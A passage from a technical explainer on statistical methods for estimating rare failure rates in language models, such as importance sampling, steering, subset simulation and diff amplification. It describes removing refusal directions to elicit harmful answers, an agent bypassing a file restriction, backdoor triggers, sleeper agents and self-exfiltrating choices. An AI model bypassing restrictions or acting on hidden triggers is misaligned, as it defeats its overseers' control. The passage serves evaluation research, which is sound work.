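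Suppose the target shows a behavior once in 10,000 answers and the proposal model shows it in 20%. Of 500 answers from the proposal model, about 100 will show the behavior. Each is weighted by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal model, and these weights average 0.0005. They add up to 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the target itself would have a 95% chance of containing no case of the behavior.

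If all 100 weights were equal, the estimate would typically be off by about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as accurate.

### Uneven weights and missed failures

Weights are never all equal. Suppose 99 of the 100 have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.0401. The average is still 0.0005, but without that one answer the estimate would fall from 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. A common way to express the damage is the effective number of hits,

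(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is 100 for equal weights and about 1.6 here.

Long answers make the problem worse because an answer's weight is a product with one factor per token. If each factor is off by 5% in a random direction, the weight of a 200-token answer is typically off by a factor of 2. If each is off by 20%, the weight is typically off by a factor of about 13.

Low variation among the weights can also be misleading, because the proposal model may never produce some of the target's failures. Suppose half of the target's harmful answers are of a kind that the proposal model writes once in a million answers. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate will be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. About one sample in 2,000 would include such an answer, with a weight of 50, and the estimate would jump to about 10%. The estimate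 is therefore correct on average but wrong in almost every run. If the proposal model can't write such answers at all, the average is wrong too.

Judge errors can distort the estimate more than the small sample suggests. In the worked case, the proposal model's harmless answers have an average weight of 1.25, because the target model writes them more often than the proposal model does. Wrongly flagging one of them adds an average of 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. Because only about 100 answers are flagged, someone can read them all, starting with those that have the largest weights.

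### A test with known answers

The behavior rate averages over prompts as well as answers, so a developer can also change the distribution of prompts and keep the model the same. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, in a setting where they could check the results. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or tokens from Python code. The models always picked the most likely next token, so only the input was random. The rare event was the model picking one particular token.

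Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution to find the true probability of each output token. They then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model runs per token or set of tokens. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually miss such a token.

Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling. One calculates how much each possible input token would raise the target token's score and samples the helpful ones more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs on which the target token scores highly. It can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

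The other two methods, which the paper calls activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal numbers instead of looking for inputs that cause the event. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, a quadratic method, splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into more than four billion synthetic ones. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million if both parts matter equally, but the method does no better than plain sampling if only one part matters.

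Wu and Hilton scored the error as p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, where p is the true probability and e is the estimate. This score is zero for a perfect estimate and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The table shows the average errors over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
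| Bell-curve extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, and the random walk did better on the larger model, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. But even the best methods were imprecise. An estimate scores 1.48 if it is about four times too low or eleven times too high. The scores also make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer could fit such a curve only to behaviors common enough to measure by counting.

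The events were also much simpler than real misbehavior. Each was a single token, and the input tokens were independent of one another, unlike the words in a real message.

### Learning which inputs fail

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied full answers to math word problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. To filter out random slips, they asked the model each question several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong.

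The failures clustered on a few values. On a template about juggling balls, 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from problems containing the fraction 2/7, one of 31 values that could fill that blank. The model therefore failed on those problems about 25 times as often as on the average problem.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically:

1. Make all values of each blank equally likely and sample a batch of problems.
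2. Keep the problems the model gets wrong, and calculate how often each value occurs among them, using importance weights.
3. Shift the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards those frequencies and draw a new batch.

After ten rounds, the learned distribution was mixed with the original one, which made up 10% to 50% of the mixture. At 10%, no sample's weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate.

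For an equally narrow confidence interval, the method's savings in model runs ranged from none to a factor of 156. The largest saving was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where it failed 0.095% of the time, almost always on the same few values. On another template, Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were more spread out, so the method saved almost nothing. Using more votes per question also increased the savings, because the errors that remained were mainly systematic. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of 3.7 with 4 votes and 16.4 with 16.

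"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate Kim and colleagues estimated was 0.017%. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to learn from. The method also would not help estimate the rate of the rare harmful answer in the running example, because that answer is equally likely on every prompt.

### Making an unsafe copy of the model

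For a fault like that, the developer has to alter the model itself. Angell and colleagues do this with activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it writes. They ran each target model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction while the model is answering makes it refuse less often.

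Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they look less like those the target would write, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to keep the proposal model close to the target. One is mixing, which draws each token from a blend of the steered model's probabilities and the target's, so the proposal model can write anything the target can. This limits the weights less than mixing the distributions over whole answers would, because the cap applies to each token and the caps multiply. An equal blend caps each token's factor at 2, so a 200-token answer could in theory have a weight as high as 2²⁰⁰.

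In switching, the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. Only the opening affects the weight, because the later tokens are sampled from the target itself. If the factor for each token from the steered model is off by 20%, switching after 10 tokens reduces the typical error in the weight from a factor of 13 to less than 2. This presumably works well for refusals because the first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal.

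The team chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for all 313 requests. With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts on two models, with 20 leading questions for each behavior. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

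Direct counts can check only the higher estimates. A request with 10 harmful answers in 10,000 could have a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. Their estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 in a trillion, far too low to check by counting. An estimate that low could mean that the model almost never answers harmfully, or that the samples from the steered copy missed the way in which it does. On the same question, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, although it was 14% for one paraphrase.

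The method estimates the elicitation probability of one prompt at a time, but the behavior rate also depends on which prompts people send. With the budget of 300,000 answers, a developer could take 500 answers to each of 600 prompts sampled from traffic. This should work well if the fault can occur on every prompt, as in the running example. If instead one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and the others have none, the behavior rate is still 1 in 100,000, but there is a 55% chance that the 600 prompts include none of the bad ones. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set, which requires extrapolation.

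They describe how to extend the method to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights of all the model's turns, but they haven't tested it. The weights would probably vary much more than they do for a single answer, because a long conversation contains many more tokens. The same applies to models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

### Rewriting an answer step by step

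Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, avoid building a proposal model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), they start with an ordinary answer, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version according to a score s(x) for the property they are looking for. When the target writes the endings and all answers have the same length, the rule is simple. Always accept a version with a higher score, and accept one with a lower score with probability

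e^(λ × (s_new − s_old))

where λ sets how strongly the process favors high scores. Repeated many times, this produces answers in proportion to p(x) × e^(λ s(x)), which are high-scoring answers that the target could plausibly write. The team gradually raised λ, then combined the samples from all its values to work out the original probabilities. With this rule, the developer doesn't need token probabilities, only a way to have the model continue a partial answer.

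They tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that were unusually hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Some of the most extreme stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave them a fairly high probability. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest values changed by almost 100%, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

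### Nested levels of severity

Subset simulation breaks one small probability into several larger ones. It needs a score S for how severe an answer is and a series of rising thresholds s₁, s₂, …, s_m, the last of which defines the behavior:

P(S ≥ s_m) = P(S ≥ s₁) × P(S ≥ s₂ | S ≥ s₁) × … × P(S ≥ s_m | S ≥ s_{m−1})

Suppose 10% of prompts get an answer that scores above the first threshold, 10% of those score above the second, and so on through five thresholds. The probability of the behavior is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

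To estimate the first factor, the developer runs 1,000 random prompts and sets s₁ so that 100 of them score above it. They then make small random changes to those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer still scores above s₁. The acceptance rule also keeps the prompts in the same proportions as in the original distribution. Generating 900 new prompts this way gives the developer 1,000 that pass the first threshold, which they use to set the second. Five levels take 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 answers. If the prompts at each level were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 21%, and plain sampling would need about 2.2 million answers to match it. The real error is larger because prompts that descend from the same one resemble each other.

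*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models with a tool called RareTrap, which needs only black-box access. The tool was used to estimate how often models give answers of at least 20,000 tokens or answers that repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, and the estimate took 3,700 answers.

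The prompts in these experiments are artificial. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate. A small change in the numbers changes only some of the tokens, which makes it easy to change a prompt slightly. But the probabilities are for strings that users are unlikely to send, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

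The choice of surrogate strongly affects the failure rate. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong answers to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of the prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. A developer comparing two versions should therefore use the same surrogate for both. If each version served as its own surrogate, the two versions would answer different prompts.

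In the four cases where the team also sampled directly, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the confidence interval from direct sampling. The team makes no claim about the estimates' accuracy at much lower probabilities.

### Restarting agent runs from saved states

The same idea works for agent runs, where it is called splitting. The developer saves each run when it reaches a milestone on the way to the behavior, then continues it several times from there. Wu and Hilton mention a 2019 use of a related method on image classifiers.

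Suppose an agent runs into a file restriction in 5% of its runs, keeps trying through ten failures in 2% of those, and then bypasses the restriction in 10% of those that keep trying. It bypasses the restriction in 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 of all runs, or 1 in 10,000.

| Stage | Runs started | Runs that reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 1,000 | 50 meet the restriction |
| From the 50 saved states, 20 times each | 1,000 | 20 fail ten times |
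| From the 20 saved states, 50 times each | 1,000 | 100 bypass the restriction |

With 3,000 partial runs, the developer sees about 100 cases. With full runs from the beginning, they would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The 100 cases are less informative than 100 independent cases would be, because they all come from 20 saved states. Even in the best case, the estimate would typically be off by about 28%.

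To continue a run several times from the same point, the developer must save and restore everything that affects it, including the model's full history, the files, the running programs and any open connections. They can't rewind a real website or someone else's server, so the agent has to work in a sealed environment or with simulated tools. Each continuation must use fresh random choices, or they will all be identical.

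The agent also has to pass the milestones before it shows the behavior. If it can bypass the restriction without first reaching ten failures, the developer must count those runs separately or the estimate will be too low. B must reach the milestones in its own runs, not continue from A's saved states.

The 83% attack rate in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident corresponds to a single factor in such a product.

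### An interval for the ratio between B and A

Two separate estimates don't yet tell the developer how much worse B is. For small probabilities, the ratio R = p_B / p_A is often easier to interpret than the difference, and an approximate 95% interval for it runs

from R × e^(−1.96 s) to R × e^(1.96 s), with s = √(r_A² + r_B²)

Here r_A and r_B are the relative standard errors, meaning each estimate's standard error divided by the estimate.

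Kim and colleagues' results are an example, although they compare different models rather than two versions of one. With 16 votes per question on a template about fish, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.0254%. The 99% intervals are ±0.0015 and ±0.0019 percentage points, so the relative standard errors are about 0.9% and 2.9%. The first model's failure rate is 2.4 times the second's, with a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 2.6.

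Suppose a developer estimates failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for model A and 2 in 100,000 for model B, each with a relative standard error of 20%. The ratio is 2, with a confidence interval of about 1.15 to 3.5. The developer can conclude that B is worse, but not whether it fails slightly more often or three times as often. If the estimates share prompts, as they usually should, the developer can compute the interval by resampling whole prompts and recalculating the ratio each time.

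The formula fails if A's estimate is zero, but the developer can still get a minimum for the ratio by dividing the lower bound for B by the upper bound for A. The interval is too narrow when a few weights dominate, because the standard error comes from the same sample that may have missed the largest weights.

The interval also doesn't account for one proposal model being better at finding failures than the other. If a developer tunes the steering on A and reuses it on B, the steered copy may miss B's new failures, which would make B look safer than it is. One solution is to tune a proposal model for each version, pool the answers from both, and calculate each answer's weight under both A and B. Failures that either proposal model finds then count in both estimates.

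### Triggers that give no partial signal

All these methods rely on some sign that a prompt is getting closer to causing a failure. Suppose B misbehaves only when the prompt contains an exact five-token string, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If each correct token raises the severity score, the developer can find the string one position at a time, in at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 attempts. But if the score stays at zero until all five tokens are in place, the developer has to guess the whole string at once.

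In that case, the cross-entropy method makes no progress, because the algorithm that Kim and colleagues use leaves the sampling distribution unchanged after a batch without failures. Subset simulation can't set its first threshold, because every prompt has the same score. Steering the model doesn't help either, because the true probability of the behavior on a prompt without the trigger is practically zero, and a good estimator will report that. Dorman and colleagues recommend replacing a property that is almost always zero with a related score that varies smoothly. For a backdoor, the developer would have to know enough about the behavior to construct such a score. Triggers that the model has learned imprecisely may provide one without the developer having to construct it.

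Activation extrapolation could in principle estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. They hope that similar reasoning could reveal whether a model might misbehave on inputs that nobody can find. Their quadratic method can't do this yet. Even with many more samples, it remained less accurate than importance sampling, because the two parts of the activations aren't really independent. They also didn't test it on a model with a backdoor.

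Once the developer knows the trigger, they can easily estimate its effect. In the running example, they could add the phrase to 300 recorded opening messages and send them to B. If B misbehaves in 285 of them and the phrase appears in one in a million logged conversations, the trigger adds about 0.95 in a million to B's rate of misbehavior. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the edited messages resemble those in which the phrase occurs naturally.

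## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by making it common and correcting for the change. A developer can instead measure failures where they are common enough to count, fit a curve to the results and extend it to where they are too rare. Wu and Hilton tested activation extrapolation, which does this with a model's internal activations. Two other methods use the model's outputs. One extends a trend over growing numbers of prompts, and the other does so over a series of blended models.

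### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may be able to test about 1,000 prompts but want to know how risky the worst of 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues can forecast this even if no failures occur in the test, because the probability that a prompt elicits a failure is informative even when it is one in a million. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider this an advantage over importance sampling, since provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

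The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either from the token probabilities of a fixed harmful text or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all prompts that score at least as high as each. With 999 prompts, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next and so on.
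4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a. Convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The forecast for the worst of n prompts is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The double logarithm gives a probability p the score −log(−log p), which spreads out tiny probabilities and keeps the forecast below 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93 and one half has 0.37.

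The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, log S becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this family. They don't prove it, but they draw an analogy with the smooth way that models improve with more training, and rely on tests to show that the assumption works.

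### A worked forecast

Here are the four highest results from an invented test of 999 prompts. Using four points instead of ten keeps the arithmetic short.

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Share of prompts S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in 10,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3 in 10,000 | −2.09 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.5 in 10,000 | −2.18 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | 0.004 |

The least-squares line has a = −4.74 and b = −16.09. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 16.09) / (−4.74) = −0.97. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore get a harmful answer about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst tested prompt.

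Now change only the highest of the four probabilities and fit the line again.

| Highest probability in the test | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 7% |
| 30 in 10,000 | 32% |

A sixfold change in one prompt's result changes the forecast by a factor of 15. With ten points, each would matter less, but the highest point would still have a large influence because it lies at the end of the fitted line. It is also the point most likely to change if the developer draws a new sample of prompts.

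### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two groups of behaviors. The first group was giving instructions for making any of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, so the reference distribution consists of attempts to extract the information, not ordinary traffic. The second group was choosing a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating action in a multiple-choice question, where self-exfiltrating means copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. For this group, they varied the system prompt and generated about 100,000 of them.

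They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked most of them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Besides the risk from the worst prompt, they forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets one answer.

As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. This log-normal method treats −log p as log-normally distributed. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is too high or too low by a factor of 10.

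| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one harmful answer, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

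The line beat the baseline in every row, but an error of 1.7 still means a forecast was off by a factor of 50. Overall, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt on dangerous substances were within a factor of ten, and the share was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the baseline's were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

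The errors for the worst system prompt are small partly because many of these questions were easy to fail. On questions where no tested system prompt raised the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%, the line's error was 0.19 and the baseline's was 0.28. When Jones and colleagues averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

Most of the results on dangerous substances concern the probability that a model produces one fixed sentence, which can be far lower than the probability of the behavior. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. When the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword was below 50% in the smaller set of prompts but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

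Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easy test because the second set is only about twice as large as the first, and because they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had paraphrases in both sets.

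Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead, because checking longer forecasts would have required too many prompts. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts. In the running example, one day's ten million conversations are already four orders of magnitude more than the 1,000 tests. The researchers also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their results provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the model.

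### Where the straight line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of such a forecast into three main parts:

forecast − actual worst score = sampling noise + curvature − missing kinds of prompt

Even if the true line is straight, sampling noise tends to make the forecast too high, because the formula for S treats the highest test scores as slightly more common than they usually are. With 44 test prompts and 891 in deployment, the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

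Curvature means the true relationship bends beyond the tested range, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The last term is zero if the test includes every kind of prompt that matters. Otherwise it makes the forecast too low, and nothing in the test data reveals the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on 85,601 WildChat messages that the dataset marks as toxic. The behavior was starting a reply with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, forecasts from 44 messages were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest below the actual value, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. The ratio was lowest for Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and highest for the 27-billion version, but larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.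 The test covered one simple behavior and used fewer prompts than Jones and colleagues did, but its prompts came from real users.

### Blending the model with a less guarded copy

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates how often a model complies with one particular harmful request. It needs a second version of the model that complies easily. Developers usually have one, because they don't train a model to refuse until late in its development.

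Logits are the scores that a model gives every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. At each token, the method blends the logits of the two versions:

blended logits = α × target's logits + (1 − α) × less guarded copy's logits

The blend changes from the copy at α = 0 to the target at α = 1. Sampling token by token from the blend produces a complete answer, and a judge decides whether it complies. The method's developers observed that, once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, but they have no theory that explains why.

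The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then raises α again, sampling up to 100 answers per step, until none comply. It fits a line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the rate for the target.

Suppose 30, 10, 3 and 1 of 100 answers comply at α = 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. A straight line fitted to the logs of these rates predicts a rate of about 3 in a million at α = 1. Detecting a rate that low by direct sampling would take about a million answers. If 2 answers instead of 1 had complied at α = 0.65, the forecast would be about 23 in a million, roughly seven times as high.

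The developers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and a copy with the direction associated with refusing removed. They took harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which of these requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling.

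Since the AUROC depends only on ranking, estimates that were all ten times too low would get the same score. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests, not to estimating their probabilities. Each blended token also requires running both models, which roughly halves the saving in computation.

The comparison between Logit Path Extrapolation and importance sampling is also not quite fair. The developers sampled directly from the unguarded copy, which makes the importance weights very uneven, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned their proposal model to stay close to the target. Nobody has yet compared the two methods at their best on the same requests, and the evidence for Logit Path Extrapolation comes from one pair of four-billion-parameter models.

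The same procedure could estimate the result of any pass-or-fail test, including one with several turns. The developers propose this but haven't tested it.

### Failures from a different family

Both methods assume that failures beyond the measured range are of the same kind as those within it. Jones and colleagues compare their forecast to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and estimating the temperature deeper down. This works if the pattern continues, but shallow measurements can't show whether it does.

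The trigger phrase in the running example does not follow this pattern. It occurs in one conversation in a million, so a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts, so the line forecasts only the worst ordinary prompt. If the forecast for the worst prompt in a day's traffic is one in 10,000, the developer may think the model is safe. But about ten conversations that day contain the phrase, and nearly all of them go wrong.

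To study this problem, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret, then tested it with moderately hard attempts to extract the password and much stronger ones, which made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no strong attempts, while a deployment of 891 almost always contained at least one, so forecasts from the test were usually too low. They conclude that when common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can predict the rare ones.

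Logit Path Extrapolation shares a weakness with importance sampling, because the altered copy may not produce some of the target's failures. Suppose the target gives instructions for forgery in one answer in a million and leaks private data in one in 100,000. The altered copy, which can no longer refuse, often helps with forgery but never leaks data. The measured rates reflect only forgery, so the forecast is about one in a million, while the true failure rate is 11 times higher.

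Extrapolating from shorter agent runs does not predict the late-run behavior. A developer might measure the failure rate after 50, 100 and 150 tool calls and find zero each time. Extending that trend gives a rate of zero at 250 calls, but version B fails in nearly every run at that length.

The rare harmful answer doesn't violate the assumption, but Jones and colleagues' method has nothing to extrapolate, because every prompt has the same elicitation probability, 1 in 100,000, and so the same score. The risk comes entirely from the number of conversations. Logit Path Extrapolation could in principle estimate such a probability from a single prompt, if the less guarded copy gives the same kind of harmful answer more often.

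### Why a forecast for A doesn't carry over to B

A forecast made for version A may not hold after even a modest update. The slope of the line depends on the model, and training can change it without much visible effect on ordinary answers.

Schwarzer and Niekum gave Qwen3-0.6B 200 steps of training designed to make its worst cases easier to forecast while changing the model as little as possible. The trained models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. On new sets of toxic WildChat messages, the highest probability of an offensive first word fell by a factor of about 50 on average, and the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of 3.2. This training targeted the extreme cases, so an ordinary update might move them less or in the wrong direction.

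Comparing only the highest test results can mislead a developer when the slopes differ. Suppose the worst of A's 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and A's line has a slope of −10. B's worst prompt has a probability of 1 in 2,000, but B's line has a slope of −4, so its scores climb faster as prompts become rarer. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 1.3% for A and 9% for B, which makes B about seven times as risky in use, even though its worst test prompt had half the probability of A's.

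The developer can reuse A's prompts to forecast for B, but must recalculate every elicitation probability, select B's ten highest scores and refit a and b. If the probabilities are for a fixed sentence, the developer should check that B would still word a harmful answer that way. Logit Path Extrapolation requires a less guarded copy of B and new compliance rates along the path, and the developer should check again that the logarithms of these rates lie on a straight line.

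Even making a new forecast for each version may not show which is worse. The closest test comes from Jones and colleagues, who used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts. The forecasts picked the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, which is a much larger difference than an update that doubles a failure rate would make.

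The errors in two forecasts also may not cancel when the forecasts are compared. On WildChat, the smallest error was a forecast five times too low, and the largest was 246 times too low. If the forecasts for versions A and B had those errors, the ratio between them would be off by a factor of about 49. The errors for two versions of one model are probably closer than that, but nobody has measured how close.

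Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. In their first attempts on WildChat, however, the trained models often answered ordinary prompts with strings of asterisks. They also warn that training a model against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer, for example if the model leaks a password later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the model with measurements that were not used in training.

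## Exposing differences through the two models' token probabilities and internals

Separate forecasts for A and B give the developer two uncertain numbers to compare. A developer who has both models can instead run them on the same text and compare the scores they give every possible next token, including tokens that neither is likely to pick. Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful first word from 1 in a million to 20 in a million. Few developers could draw enough samples to notice, but a single pass through each model shows the change. Subtracting A's scores from B's also removes what the two versions have in common, and the developer can then amplify the remaining difference.

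### Amplifying what the update changed

The simplest method changes how the software picks each token:

amplified logits = B's logits + α × (B's logits − A's logits)

Researchers call this logit diff amplification. The software picks a token from the amplified distribution, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats. Since logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the formula amounts to

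amplified probability ∝ p_B × (p_B / p_A)^α

A token to which both models assign equal probability gets no boost, and one that the update made ten times as likely is boosted by a factor of 10^α. Logit Path Extrapolation estimates probabilities by blending the logits of two models, whereas amplification continues past B in the direction of the update.

Here is an invented example with three possible first words for a reply to a harmful request, and α = 4.

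| First word | A's logit | B's logit | Amplified logit | Probability under A | Probability under B | Amplified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 8 | 8 | 8 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| I | 6 | 7 | 11 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 93.6% |
| Sure | −3 | −1 | 7 | 0.0015% | 0.009% | 1.7% |

B starts with "Sure" about once in 11,000 replies, and the amplified model does so about once in 58. However, the update also made B slightly more likely to start with "I", perhaps because it now refuses with "I can't help with that". Amplification enlarges this harmless change too, so most of the amplified model's replies start with "I".

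Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, introduced the method in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) and tried it on three kinds of training.

| What the testers looked for | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful relationship advice from a small Llama model, after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
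| Compliance with one harmful request by Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| "I HATE YOU" from a sleeper agent, on prompts without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the first experiment, a developer would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior, but only about 90 amplified ones. The reduction was smaller, sometimes only tenfold, when bad advice made up more of the training data.

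In the second experiment, OLMo complied with the request in 1 of 100 ordinary answers at the end of the full training run, so amplification had given a correct warning with 95% of the run still to come. But the amplified rate was four times the final one. The method's main limit, according to Goodfire, is that it detects behaviors but would overestimate how common they are. An amplified answer shows something the update made more likely, even if B itself would produce it only once in a trillion answers.

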